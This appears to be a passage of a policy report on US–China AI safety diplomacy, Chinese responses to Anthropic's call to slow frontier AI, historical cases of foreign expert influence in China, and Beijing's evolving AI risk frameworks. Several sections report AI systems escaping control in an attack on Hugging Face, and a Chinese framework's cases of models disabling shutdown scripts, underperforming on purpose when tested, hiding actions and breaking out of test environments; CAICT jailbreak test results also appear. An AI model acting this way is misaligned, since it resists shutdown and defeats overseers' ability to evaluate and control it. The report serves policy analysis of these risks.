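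Proof of an American model's power can make Beijing want to catch up, as it did after ChatGPT, or the audience may draw a different lesson. When American investigators published evidence that AI agents can escape control, much of the Chinese coverage used it to promote Chinese AI. Hugging Face had examined its logs with GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, because the safeguards on commercial frontier models blocked the details of the attack. The state news agency Xinhua wrote that the Chinese model had "saved the day", although ChinaTalk concludes that Hugging Face used it mostly to investigate afterwards. State-led channels on the social network Weibo pushed the hashtag "OpenAI lost control of its model".

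### Why Chinese analysts doubt American warnings

The Geopolitechs article, written by a participant in unofficial dialogues, describes the objections that Chinese participants and analysts were raising in May 2026. Many of them concern chips. Chinese analysts find it hard to believe that a safety proposal is about mutual security if Washington treats China as a strategic rival and keeps tightening limits on its access to hardware. In KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked what cooperation on frontier safety would look like if the United States wants it while restricting China's computing power.

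Chinese experts also point to how little the United States regulates AI. China has filing requirements and content rules, while the United States has no general federal AI law. Some ask why Americans should lead the conversation, and others think a country that was truly worried would regulate its own companies first. American participants answer that California has a law on frontier AI and that existing federal rules on consumer protection and cybersecurity also apply to AI.

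Washington has since shown that it can act quickly. In June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a private letter about the company's new model, Claude Fable 5, and the model went offline three days after its launch, according to ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*. But the letter restricted foreigners' access to the model, so Beijing may have seen it as one more export control.

Chinese observers fear that Congress or a later president will undo any agreement, and that a future administration could use China's own concessions as evidence that China had failed to comply. In Fearon's terms, a president can tie his own hands but not his successor's. The fear is reasonable, because the dialogue that began in Geneva in 2024 did not outlast the Biden administration.

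Even an offer of verifiable evidence can arouse suspicion. Some Chinese experts worry that joint evaluations would let Americans gather intelligence on Chinese labs. Beijing would probably not accept a "white-box" inspection, in which testers see a model's weights and code. A "black-box" inspection keeps these hidden, but neither side could easily verify the other's promises. Chinese testers could avoid the spying problem by running published tests on Chinese models themselves, but the Americans would have to trust the results.

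These objections are weak evidence of why a government disbelieves a warning, because one that simply wanted better chips, or no limits on its AI, would raise the same ones. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* notes that Trump has been open to selling China Nvidia's H200 chips and that Beijing has avoided them to develop its own industry. If chip controls were the main reason for disbelief, that offer should have built some trust, and there is little sign that it did. But Washington was still withholding its best chips, and Chinese officials could easily have seen the offer as a way to keep China dependent.

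### Amodei's call to slow down

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei gave Beijing a warning that combined most of these problems. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development. The Hugging Face attack had also alarmed him, and he feared that a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He wanted companies to improve their models more slowly and use the time to make them safer.

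The plan had three steps. The first was to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with access much like an employee's, and the company committed to this immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

In the same essay, Amodei urged Washington not to sell China advanced chips or chipmaking equipment, to crack down on smuggling and unauthorised distillation, and to keep a lead "as large as possible", NDTV reported. He told CBS News that his "toughest dilemma" was what would happen if China did not slow down too, according to NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*. Seeking a large lead is consistent with calling for a slowdown, because a country that is far ahead can slow down without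 losing first place.

For a Chinese reader, though, the same logic removes the costly signal. Amodei wrote that pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". An insincere American would also refuse to give up that lead. Outside evaluators are a burden for Anthropic, but they do not help China catch up.

Chinese officials responded within two days. Guo Jiakun of the foreign ministry said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance. Global Times' *Targeting China's AI* described the essay as a "Cold War playbook" for choking off China, widening the gap and only then negotiating. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commerce Ministry called the essay proof that Washington wants technological hegemony, but KPBS links the ministry's criticism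 to an American advisory on distillation.

*Global Times* also interviewed Xiao Qian, the Tsinghua scholar who has warned that a government could mistake an AI accident for an attack. According to Stan, Xiao pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. So even someone who takes AI accidents seriously looked first at what Anthropic stood to gain.

But Chinese state media did not deny the danger, even as they rejected Amodei's remedy and his motives. The *Global Times* commentary called runaway technology a challenge for all of humanity. *China Daily* accused the American companies of trying to blunt China's advance but supported the planned safety dialogue between the two governments, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. Trump had also rejected the remedy, telling reporters that "whoever wins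 AI wins", so Chinese officials were hearing an American executive warn of catastrophe while his own president talked about a race.

The reaction among Chinese engineers may matter more, because they build the models. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* describes a viral blog post that Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher, published the day after the essay appeared. Liu expected AI to match his own specialist skills within a year, but he kept working on it because he thought other companies would build it if he stopped. He stayed at DeepSeek partly because he especially did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI, which he compared to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. Most commenters supported him, and some dismissed Amodei's talk of major risks as alarmism. A viral post and its comments are a poor sample of Chinese engineers, but Liu's case shows how fear of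 an American lead can keep someone in the race despite misgivings about it.

ChinaTalk argues that Chinese analysts underestimate how sincere Americans like Amodei are. Analysts in Beijing study balance sheets and polls to explain what American executives do, and they look for a coordinated plot against China. In Seoul last summer, a Chinese man who had long worked around AI was baffled to hear that Amodei might simply believe in democracy and in the power of AI. Knowing these Americans better could correct that mistake, but it would not remove the bias in Crawford and Sobel's sense. Amodei sincerely wants the United States to stay ahead, so a Chinese official who understood him perfectly would still discount his advice to slow down.

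Amodei returned to the subject in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The outside evaluators had started work, and he wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. The American blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the company sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't. Amodei also welcomed the new US–China hotline for AI incidents. But he still wanted Washington to maintain export controls while seeking China's cooperation on safety, the part of his message that Chinese readers trusted least.

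## Have foreign experts changed party policy before?

Despite Beijing's suspicion of foreign motives, outsiders have had some influence since the 1970s on Chinese decisions about family size, economic reform, nuclear testing, the protection of nuclear material and commercial hacking, though how much is debatable. In the first four cases, the outsiders included scientists or economists with relevant expertise. The agreement on hacking followed a threat of sanctions, so it helps show what pressure can do without persuasion.

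### Why leaders turn to experts

Political scientists use the term "epistemic community" for a network of experts whose shared knowledge shapes policy. Peter Haas gave the standard definition in *Introduction* (1992), the opening article of a journal issue on the subject. The members may belong to different professions, but they share values, beliefs about what causes a problem, standards for judging evidence, and a policy goal. These beliefs and standards set them apart from an interest group. Haas argues that they would withdraw from the debate if new findings undermined their account of the problem, while an interest group would carry on. In disputes over whaling, for example, he distinguishes whale biologists from the industry's managers and environmental campaigners.

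To influence policy, such a community needs leaders who are unsure what to do. Often only a crisis makes them unsure, and a scientific report can cause one. The experts also need access to the leaders, and their training and reputation help them get it. They can then explain causes and effects, rule out some options, and sometimes show leaders an interest they did not know they had. Their influence is most likely to last if they gain power inside the bureaucracy.

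Haas's contributors drew on two views of how much leaders learn from experts. In one, leaders defer to anyone with credible technical advice. In the other, they take only advice that serves their existing aims or helps them build a coalition. Leaders can also blame the experts if the policy goes wrong. Haas adds that experts whom leaders consult for political reasons may still move policy towards goals the leaders did not have in mind.

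### Song Jian and the one-child policy

In the spring of 1975, a Chinese delegation arrived unannounced at a technical university in Twente, in the Netherlands. The professor who should have hosted its mathematicians was away, so a young colleague, Geert Jan Olsder, looked after a rocket scientist called Song Jian. Olsder told Waning, in *How the Chinese one-child policy sprouted by chance at the UT*, that he described his group's population research to Song over a beer. The researchers had imagined an island that nobody enters or leaves, and asked how to correct an undesirable age distribution. They were inspired by the Club of Rome, whose 1972 report *The Limits to Growth* had warned that a growing world population would run up against the planet's limits.

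The island problem belongs to control theory, the mathematics of steering a system towards a target. An engineer guiding a missile tracks its position and speed and adjusts its course, much as a population planner tracks the number of people at each age and adjusts the number of births. Song was an expert on missile guidance, and he had faster computers than China's demographers. According to Marketplace (2010), an American radio programme that interviewed the anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh, he used the same formulas for population as for missiles and changed only the inputs.

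Song also had the leaders' trust. He was a protégé of Qian Xuesen, Mao's former science adviser. Greenhalgh explains in UC Irvine's *Of Population Projections and Projectiles* (2010) that Mao's rule had essentially demolished sociology and demography, while most defence scientists could keep working. As a result, few people in China were qualified to challenge Song's figures.

Those figures needed challenging because China's population growth was already slowing. *Song Jian* (2011), an admiring profile in China Daily, recounts that in 1977 Song found that the population had grown by an average of 2.5 percent a year for ten years. He concluded that it would reach four billion by 2050 unless growth slowed. But growth had fallen to 1.57 percent by 1975, after a coercive campaign for later marriages and fewer births, according to *Challenging Myths About China's One-Child Policy* (Whyte, Wang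 and Cai, 2015). A population doubles in about 44 years at that rate, compared with 28 years at 2.5 percent. The average woman was having nearly six children around 1970 and fewer than three by the end of the decade.

Song's group decided that China's ideal population in about 2080 was 700 million or less, and that reaching it would take close to one child per woman. Liang Zhongtang, a Chinese critic, objected in key meetings that many rural families would find one child unthinkable. Song won the argument, and the government launched the one-child policy in 1980. In 1983 alone, medical workers performed 14.4 million abortions and 20.7 million sterilisations, many of them on people who had not consented.

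Scholars disagree about how much Song influenced the one-child policy. The publisher's summary of Greenhalgh's *Just One Child* describes a handful of aerospace engineers who "hijacked the population policymaking process". In an earlier article, *Missile Science, Population Science* (2005), Greenhalgh argues that Song boldly and arbitrarily modified the Club of Rome's work and persuaded the leaders that his solution was the only way out. Whyte and colleagues attribute the policy mainly to the leaders. In their account, Deng Xiaoping and his colleagues were desperate to raise income per head and had begun to consider a one-child rule in 1978, before they saw Song's projections. Song then gave them a scientific-sounding reason for it. Olsder also believes the policy would have come without Song, though perhaps later or in a different form.

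Song probably had more influence on how strict the one-child policy was and how quickly it came than on whether China would limit births at all. But from 1984, officials in most rural areas relaxed the limit, letting couples have a second child if their first was a girl.

Ending the policy took much longer than starting it. In 2001 scholars from China's leading population institutes formed a team to study the policy's effects. *The End of China's One-Child Policy* (Wang, Gu and Cai, 2016) recounts how they appealed to the government in 2004, 2009 and 2015 to relax or end it. The scholars had far better data than Song, including a pilot study in Jiangsu province which found that families were having few children mostly by choice. The government allowed some couples a second child in 2013, and by August 2015 only about 15 percent of those eligible had applied, much as the study implied. It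 allowed all couples to have two children from 2016. Wang and colleagues, who had campaigned for the change, think it came at least a decade late. They blame leaders who had made population control part of their claim to rule, and a bureaucracy that had grown up to enforce the policy.

### The economists on the Bashan

The best-known case of foreign advice in China was a conference on the Yangtze cruise ship *Bashan* in September 1985. Seven years of reform had made farmers richer, but growth was out of control, prices were rising and state-owned factories were resisting change. Conservatives in the party were ready to stop the reforms. Premier Zhao Ziyang, who was in charge of the reforms, wanted new ideas. The research arm of the state commission for economic reform sponsored the conference, and the World Bank invited the foreign guests, according to Caixin Global's *How the Compass Used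 to Steer China's Reforms First Took Form* (2018).

James Tobin, an American Nobel laureate, explained how governments manage demand. After looking at a sheet of Chinese statistics, he said the country needed to bring inflation below 7 percent as soon as possible. Alexander Cairncross had experience managing the British economy. János Kornai, a Hungarian whose book *Economics of Shortage* argued that central planning always produces empty shelves and queues, made the deepest impression. He had come to talk about whether Western policy tools could work in a socialist economy. When he heard that the Chinese had not yet settled on a goal for their reforms, he sketched the possible systems on a blackboard and recommended one in which firms would compete in markets and the state would manage the economy as a whole through its budget, the money supply and the law.

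Zhao and the economists around him brought the idea into the party. The Chinese participants sent the leaders an internal report, and within weeks Zhao was using Kornai's analysis in party meetings to explain why state firms invested too much. Party elders complained that reformers were fawning over foreign theories, but Zhao defended the reformers. In 1987 the Party Congress approved a formula under which the state would manage the market and the market would guide enterprises.

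Kornai's listeners had already given up on central planning. Batson (2017), in *The lasting influence of "Kornai fever" in China*, notes that they were also uneasy about leaving the economy to random market forces. Many of them later said that Kornai had helped them see where they wanted to go. The reformers did not have a clear description of the system they wanted until Kornai gave them one, and Haas would count that as influence because they learned from it which policies to pursue. That would hold even if, as a sceptic could say, Zhao had already chosen his direction and was collecting famous names to support it.

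The party removed Zhao in 1989 for opposing the crackdown on the Tiananmen protests, and his accusers cited his contacts with foreign economists as evidence that he had wanted to abandon socialism. Yet four years later, China wrote a "socialist market economy" into its constitution. The government said little about the foreigners' role and presented the change as the party's own achievement, according to the publisher's description of Gewirtz's *Unlikely Partners* (2017), the main history of these exchanges. Gewirtz, later a Biden official, wrote the book partly to correct that account. If Chinese officials adopt a foreign idea about AI, they will have good reason not to mention where they got it.

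### Why China signed the nuclear test ban

Arms control was an idea among experts before it became policy. In *The emergence of cooperation*, Adler (1992) traces it to a community of American strategists and scientists, whose several factions agreed mainly in opposing the same rivals. Politicians took up some of the community's ideas, which then spread to other countries.

China came late to arms control, and in the early 1980s few Chinese specialists worked on it full time. That changed as diplomats took part in the UN's disarmament talks in Geneva and weapons scientists began to meet Americans. From 1988 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences held regular meetings with a Chinese group that included people from the nuclear weapons laboratory. The Americans included Wolfgang Panofsky, a Stanford physicist who had advised President Eisenhower on how to detect Soviet tests. Because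 the Chinese participants designed China's weapons, they could judge technical arguments about a test ban for themselves, and the leadership needed their advice on whether the country could do without testing.

China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on 24 September 1996, the day it opened for signature. China had conducted 45 nuclear tests and the United States more than 1,000, so the treaty would make it harder for China to catch up in warhead design. Under the realist model, that would be a reason not to sign.

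In *Social States* (2008), Johnston, the scholar of Ming dynasty strategy, described three ways taking part in international institutions can change how a government behaves. Its officials may copy what others do, others may persuade them, or they may start to care about winning approval and avoiding blame. He thought the wish for approval mattered most in China's decision to sign the test ban. China wanted to look like a responsible major power, and most other countries, including the developing countries it claimed to speak for, wanted the treaty. He found little sign that rewards or threats had led China to sign. During the negotiations, Beijing dropped its demand for an exception for "peaceful" nuclear explosions rather than be the country that held up the treaty.

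But China may have signed simply because it had finished its tests. In 1986 two of its leading weapons designers, Deng Jiaxian and Yu Min, warned the leadership that the nuclear powers might soon agree to stop testing, and urged it to speed up China's programme before they did. China kept testing while the United States, Russia and Britain observed a moratorium, and held its last announced test on 29 July 1996, eight weeks before it signed. Outside analysts generally think the final series of tests helped China perfect smaller warheads for new mobile missiles.

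Foreign pressure explains less of the policy change. Japan froze most of its grant aid to China in August 1995 to protest Chinese nuclear tests, but China carried out two more the following summer.

The end of China's testing programme explains when it signed the treaty very well, but it doesn't explain as well why China signed at all, because after 45 tests it could still have learned plenty from a 46th. Concern for its reputation may have persuaded Beijing to accept a ban, and its weapons designers may have told it when it could stop testing. American scientists had helped to create a group of Chinese experts who understood the treaty, but there is no good evidence that they changed the leaders' minds about whether testing was wrong or dangerous. Neither China nor the United States has ratified the treaty.

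### Sharing nuclear safety technology with a rival

A safety technology can help both sides even if they remain enemies. In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding asks why the United States has shared some nuclear safety technologies with its rivals and withheld others. Sharing too little information leaves a rival's weapons no safer, but sharing too much may help the rival learn how American weapons work or make its own more usable.

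Ding argues that how a safety technology passes between rivals depends on how complicated it is. Permissive action links are locks that stop anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without a code. The first ones were fairly simple, so Soviet engineers could do a lot with just the basic idea. John McNaughton, a Pentagon official, described them in a public speech in December 1962, partly so that Moscow would hear. Later locks were built deep into the warhead, and an engineer couldn't explain how to copy one without discussing the design of the weapon around it. Ding argues that rivals share this kind of technology only when their scientists have worked together long enough to trust one another.

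China became interested in such locks in the 1990s, when American and Chinese weapons laboratories were holding exchanges. The United States did not share them, but it did share ways of guarding and accounting for nuclear material, which reveal much less about a warhead. In July 1998 the two sides demonstrated these methods together at a nuclear institute near Beijing. Then a committee of the US Congress accused China of stealing American warhead designs, and the laboratory exchanges collapsed. Cooperation on protecting material later resumed, and in 2016 a training centre for nuclear security opened in Beijing with American help.

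The change in Chinese practice was modest, and China had its own reasons for it. It was building many nuclear power stations, and after the attacks of September 2001 most governments worried more about stolen material. Still, the Americans offered something useful that Chinese laboratories could try themselves, and Beijing did not have to give up any weapons or admit fault to accept it.

Some AI safeguards, such as a test of whether a model can find flaws in software, resemble the early locks because a developer can copy the idea from a published description. Others depend on how a company trains its models, so explaining them fully could also teach a rival to build better models. If Ding is right, American and Chinese engineers would need to know each other well before their governments let them discuss this second kind, but the laboratory exchanges of the 1990s lasted barely four years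 before politics ended them.

### The 2015 agreement on commercial hacking

In the early 2010s, hackers working for the Chinese state were stealing designs and business plans from American companies. In 2013 the security firm Mandiant traced many of the thefts to an army unit in Shanghai, and in 2014 the US Justice Department charged five of the unit's officers. Beijing denied the accusations. In August 2015, a month before Xi's state visit, *The Washington Post* reported that the Obama administration was preparing sanctions on Chinese companies that had profited from the thefts. Xi sent Meng Jianzhu, the party's top security official, to Washington for several days of urgent talks.

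During the visit, Xi and Obama agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets to give its own companies an advantage. The agreement did not cover ordinary espionage. The Americans had spent years trying to persuade Beijing that stealing for a company differed from stealing for a state, and Beijing accepted the distinction within weeks once it faced consequences for refusing. The published evidence about the Shanghai unit helped make the threat of punishment believable, because it proved that Washington could identify the hackers.

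The agreement's effect is disputed. In June 2016 the security firm FireEye, Mandiant's owner, reported that 72 hacking groups it believed were based in China were breaking into fewer than ten networks a month, down from about 60 in early 2013. But the fall began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. By then Xi was reorganising the army and punishing corruption, which made it harder for military hackers to earn money on the side. The American charges may also have led the hackers to be more careful and choose fewer targets. By late 2018 US officials were accusing China of breaking its promise.

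Kimmel calls the agreement "short-lived and unenforceable" and blames its wording. The agreement banned theft only when it was intended to help a company, and neither government trusts the other to judge intent. A promise about an AI model's purpose would have the same weakness.

### What the cases have in common

The table sets the five cases, and the scholars' long campaign against the one-child policy, beside the conditions that seem to have helped.

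| Case | Trusted insider | Problem the leaders already had | Evidence China could check | Low cost to the party's power | Outside pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting the one-child policy, 1980 | Yes, a leading missile scientist | Yes, slow growth in income per head | In theory, but few people were able to | Yes, it extended state control | None |
| Market reform, 1985–87 | Yes, the premier and his economists | Yes, inflation and wasteful factories | Yes, from daily experience | Fairly low for the party, high for the planners | Little |
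| Signing the test ban, 1996 | Yes, weapons scientists | Partly, China's reputation | Yes | Moderate, and lower after the last tests | Yes, mostly on reputation |
| Protecting nuclear material, 1990s onwards | Yes, the nuclear laboratories | Partly | Yes | Yes | Little |
| Commercial hacking, 2015 | A senior official, but no expert | No, the victims were American | Partly | Yes, on paper | Yes, threatened sanctions |
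| Ending the one-child policy, 2004–15 | Respected scholars without a powerful patron | Not in the leaders' view at first | Yes, from Chinese surveys | No, officials had built careers on it | Little |

The two attempts to change population policy show that good evidence was neither necessary for influence nor enough to secure it. Song had weak data, but he answered a question the leaders were already asking, and his answer gave the state more control. His projections became policy within about two years. The later scholars had strong data but asked the state to give up control, and their first appeal waited more than nine years for even a partial response. The quality of the evidence did affect whether the resulting policy made sense.

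The foreigners' nationalities probably mattered too. Neither Hungary nor the Netherlands had much to gain from what China decided, so Kornai and Olsder had little of the bias that makes a rival's advice hard to believe. Tobin was American, but in 1985 the United States and China were partners against the Soviet Union.

Outside pressure was the main force in only one case, commercial theft. It produced a quick promise and perhaps a few years of restraint, but there is no sign that Chinese officials came to believe it was wrong to steal commercial secrets. Market reform lasted much longer because powerful people in China had come to want it.

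These lessons rest on a small and biased sample, because historians seldom write books about conferences that changed nothing. Milton Friedman, for example, lectured in China in 1980 and made little impression, although he was more famous than Kornai. Many failed ideas may also have had a trusted insider behind them, so the successes alone cannot show that having one guarantees influence. The failure of the scholars who opposed the one-child policy is a partial check on this bias, but one case cannot show how often such efforts fail. Haas noted that most studies of scientists' effect on American policy had found it slight and short-lived, and there is no obvious reason to expect more in China. The party also habitually hides foreign influence, so some successes may be missing from the sample too.

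### How far AI matches

Some of the conditions that helped in these cases also hold for AI. The problem is new, and the leaders seem unsure about it. People told Matt Sheehan that they did not yet know what they thought about AI safety, which is when Haas expects experts to matter most. Mythos and the attack on Hugging Face were the kind of shock that leads officials to seek advice. China has well-connected scientists, such as Andrew Yao, who could take a warning to the top leaders. Its laboratories can also repeat many foreign findings on Chinese models, which puts them in a better position than Liang Zhongtang was in when he tried to dispute Song's computer results.

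AI safety researchers are only partly an epistemic community in Haas's sense, though. They share many testing methods but disagree about how likely a loss of control is and what governments should do about it. Many also work for companies that sell AI. A Chinese official who doubts that Anthropic would drop its warnings if the evidence contradicted them sees the company as an interest group and will discount what it says. Scientists from a country with no leading AI company might get a hearing more easily, as Kornai did.

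How closely AI safety matches these past cases depends most on what the experts ask for. Testing models for their ability to help hackers resembles protecting nuclear material, because Beijing already worries about the danger, Chinese laboratories can do the work, and the party gives up almost nothing. Protecting against loss of control over AI is a harder case, but it could appeal to the leaders as the one-child policy did, by giving the state more to supervise.

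That appeal carries a risk. Song's forecast frightened the leaders into a drastic policy before anyone had properly checked his assumptions. A foreign forecast of AI catastrophe could have a similar effect if it reached Xi through one trusted scientist and nobody else was able to dispute it. The leaders might respond with harsh controls on public use of AI, which would do little to make the most advanced models safer. It would help if several Chinese laboratories tested the forecast and were free to disagree about it.

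Of the AI policies that foreign experts might encourage, a slowdown in frontier AI has the least support from past cases. China would give up far more by slowing down than it did by adopting any of the measures that foreign scientists helped bring about, except possibly the test ban. China accepted that ban after its weapons designers had run the tests they most needed, and when most of the world was waiting for it to sign. Chinese AI companies are still trying to catch up, and there is no treaty on slowing AI that Beijing could be blamed for refusing.

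## How far has Beijing's position on frontier AI risk moved?

Beijing's language on frontier AI risk has changed a lot since 2023, more than its rules have. Chinese officials now say AI models have begun to show loss of control in tests, but no binding rule requires developers to test their best models for it. The state still mostly lets leading labs release powerful models without visible checks for dangerous abilities.

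### What Chinese leaders have said

In July 2023, before the Bletchley summit and before any official talks on AI with Washington, China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, warned the Security Council that AI could become a "runaway wild horse". He wanted people to be able to press a stop button at critical moments, and asked governments to prevent risks beyond human control. His speech appears in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo that collects encouraging statements by Chinese officials and scientists. It was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants an international halt to the development of superhuman AI.

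Beijing's diplomats were already talking about loss of control three years ago. Since then, more senior officials have taken up the subject. In July 2024 the Third Plenum included the supervision of AI safety in a major party decision, but did not specify which dangers this covered. In January 2025 Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum in Davos that reckless competition between countries would produce a "gray rhino", a large and obvious threat that everyone ignores. That April, Xi spoke of unprecedented risks from AI at the Politburo study session.

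Xi went further in 2026. At another Politburo session in January, he warned about losing control of future technologies in general. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, he called for constant improvement of measures to prevent AI from escaping control. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, wrote in DigiChina's *Forum* on the conference that this was the first time Xi was known to have mentioned losing control of AI specifically.

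Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group noticed a change in emphasis too. Chinese leaders used to leave AI safety to the end of a speech or mention it in passing, but Xi gave "inherent and secondary" risks a prominent place. China's technical standards committee uses the same terms to classify AI risks. Lu thought the leadership had treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem while Chinese models lagged, and was taking it up as those models approached the frontier.

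Arcesati was more cautious about what Xi meant. The day before his speech, the party's main theoretical journal had published an essay that defined human control broadly, as preserving human judgement and power in the age of AI. Under that definition, human control would fail if a worker let a chatbot do his thinking, even if the chatbot did exactly as he asked. Arcesati was unsure whether China's leaders shared foreign researchers' worries about alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend.

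On 19 November 2026, Xi raised the subject with Trump in Shenzhen. According to Global Times (2026), he said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. Xi's request was hardly more specific than Zhang Jun's in 2023, but it came from the party's leader, speaking directly to China's main rival.

### Three versions of one framework

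The AI Safety Governance Framework gives a more detailed record of change, because the standards committee TC260 has issued a new version every September since 2024. The CAC guides the work, and the 2025 version lists companies such as Alibaba and Huawei in its acknowledgements. All three versions are guidance, not law.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) already warned that AI could greatly reduce the skill needed to make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and that a future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and try to seize control from humans. But it put the takeover scenario at the end of a list of ethical risks, just after changing attitudes to employment and fertility, and suggested very little to prevent it. The closest measure was emergency controls for AI in government departments and critical infrastructure. The framework did not list models that deceive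 their testers as a risk, and it dealt with open-weight models only indirectly, through flaws that spread when developers build on someone else's model.

The 2025 version of the framework explains in more detail how AI could cause harm. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, list the misuse of AI for weapons among the subjects on which the framework had evolved significantly. The 2024 version already included this danger and one of the main countermeasures, keeping sensitive weapons data out of training. The 2025 version added a description of how terrorists might get weapons knowledge from models that look up documents as they answer.

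The drafters added more on loss of control. According to The Straits Times, the scenario now began with a sudden leap in an AI's intelligence, and preventing loss of control became one of the framework's governing principles. The drafters proposed circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. They also warned that criminals could use open-weight models to train malicious ones, though the only remedy they proposed was better assessment of the flaws that open-weight models pass on. *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, describes another addition, a five-grade risk scale from low to extremely serious.

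In 2026 TC260 began to describe some of these dangers as things that had already happened. The preface to its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) warns of a self-accelerating trend in which AI improves its own algorithms, and raises the question of whether this could move too fast for people to predict and control. A separate box describes cases from industry reports. One model disabled the script meant to shut it down. Another recognised that it was being tested and did worse on purpose, or hid what it had done, to get a better verdict. Others broke out of their test environments into real external systems to improve their scores. This last case matches the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, although TC260 does not name any company.

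The drafters also moved this behaviour to a different part of the framework. The framework now lists deceiving evaluators, hiding abilities and refusing instructions as flaws of models themselves, alongside made-up answers. This presents them to engineers as problems to fix in current products, whereas the 2024 version mentioned them as a possibility in the distant future. The drafters acknowledge that such behaviour makes safety tests less reliable.

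Other parts of Beijing's position have changed little. The 2026 drafters still call innovation in AI the "first priority". Like the 2024 drafters, they list other countries' export controls as a safety risk because these could cut off China's supply of chips and software. So when a Chinese negotiator offers to discuss AI safety risks, China's official list of those risks includes American chip controls.

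### What developers have to do

China's main binding rules on generative AI apply to companies that offer a service to the public in mainland China. Depending on the service, a company may have to pass a security assessment and file with the regulator before launch. After launch, companies must police content, protect users and label AI-generated material. The rules also partly cover training, since they govern how companies handle and annotate data, and regulators can inspect the data and algorithms.

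Poe Zhao, a Chinese technology analyst, told The Indian Express that these rules do not give independent evaluators a continuing role inside a lab while it develops a model. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had proposed such a role in September. In China, developers can commission outside assessments, and Chinese standards envisage outside bodies testing open models, but outside testers have no right to monitor training. The 2026 framework advises developers to check safety during training but does not require it. American law does not require embedded evaluators either, so the comparison is between Chinese rules and a proposal that one American company has adopted voluntarily.

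Zhao pointed to open-weight models as one gap left by the focus on public services, because publishing the weights may not clearly count as providing a service. Models that a lab uses only internally are probably another. A lab using a model to help design its successor would not be serving the public, but the self-improvement that worries TC260 would happen through this kind of internal use.

Beijing has begun to write rules for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. In May 2026 the CAC, the economic planner and the industry ministry issued guidelines that name "operational loss of control" as a risk. Under the guidelines, developers should get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from an agent's improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over its decisions. Work has also started on a mandatory national standard for the safety of agents. Brian Tse,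 the head of Concordia AI, called it the first of its kind in the world, according to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*. In July TC260 published a voluntary practice guide on using agents securely, and in September it asked for comments on a second voluntary guide, about developing them.

Standards can become binding quickly in China. TC260 published a draft plan for AI safety standards four months after the 2024 framework, and within another nine months some standards on labelling AI-generated content were in force. Ten days after the 2025 framework came out, TC260 invited organisations to help write a formal standard for grading risks. But labelling helps the party control information, which has always been its main concern in AI regulation, so a standard on loss of control may take longer.

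A general AI law is further off. The State Council announced plans for one in 2023, but later legislative plans were vaguer, according to Concordia AI. In August 2026 Sun Xiaobo, the senior Foreign Ministry official for AI, told a UN meeting that China was speeding up its research into broader legislation. Without such a law, Chinese regulation of frontier AI does not require regular red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Zhang Linghan, a law professor, said in an interview that it depends mainly on researchers behaving ethically and reporting problems to the government. Jeffrey Ding's ChinAI newsletter summarised the interview in *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026).

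### What CAICT's tests found

CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, tests models regularly. It launched its safety benchmark in 2024. In July 2025 it assessed 15 open-source coding models for faulty code and for their usefulness to attackers. Nine of the models were from Alibaba, four from Zhipu (now Z.ai) and two from DeepSeek. CAICT rated one model's risk as controllable, three as low, nine as medium and two as high.

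In the tests, people without expertise got working attack code from the models in 32.7 percent of attempts, and 9.5 percent of the outputs could do real harm without any changes. When testers used more sophisticated prompts to get round the safeguards, the models refused less than 40 percent of the time. They resisted 53.7 percent of requests to rewrite existing code for malicious purposes. The institute that produced these figures is under a ministry that wants Chinese AI companies to succeed, so it had little reason to exaggerate the danger.

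CAICT's testing is still a weak form of regulation, though. Companies sign up to take part and receive certificates, and CAICT usually conceals which model got which result. It published the coding results in full in a November 2025 report, which also proposed an order of priorities for governing AI. Loss of control ranked as a medium-to-low priority because CAICT judged that the harm would be very severe but was unlikely in the near term. The report did not discuss nuclear, biological or chemical weapons.

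Ten months later, TC260 described a much more immediate danger. That does not prove that Chinese officials had changed their minds, because TC260 and CAICT answer to different agencies, and CAICT has not published a new ranking. But CAICT's judgement is probably out of date, because it came before Mythos and the Hugging Face attack.

### Chinese labs and their new models

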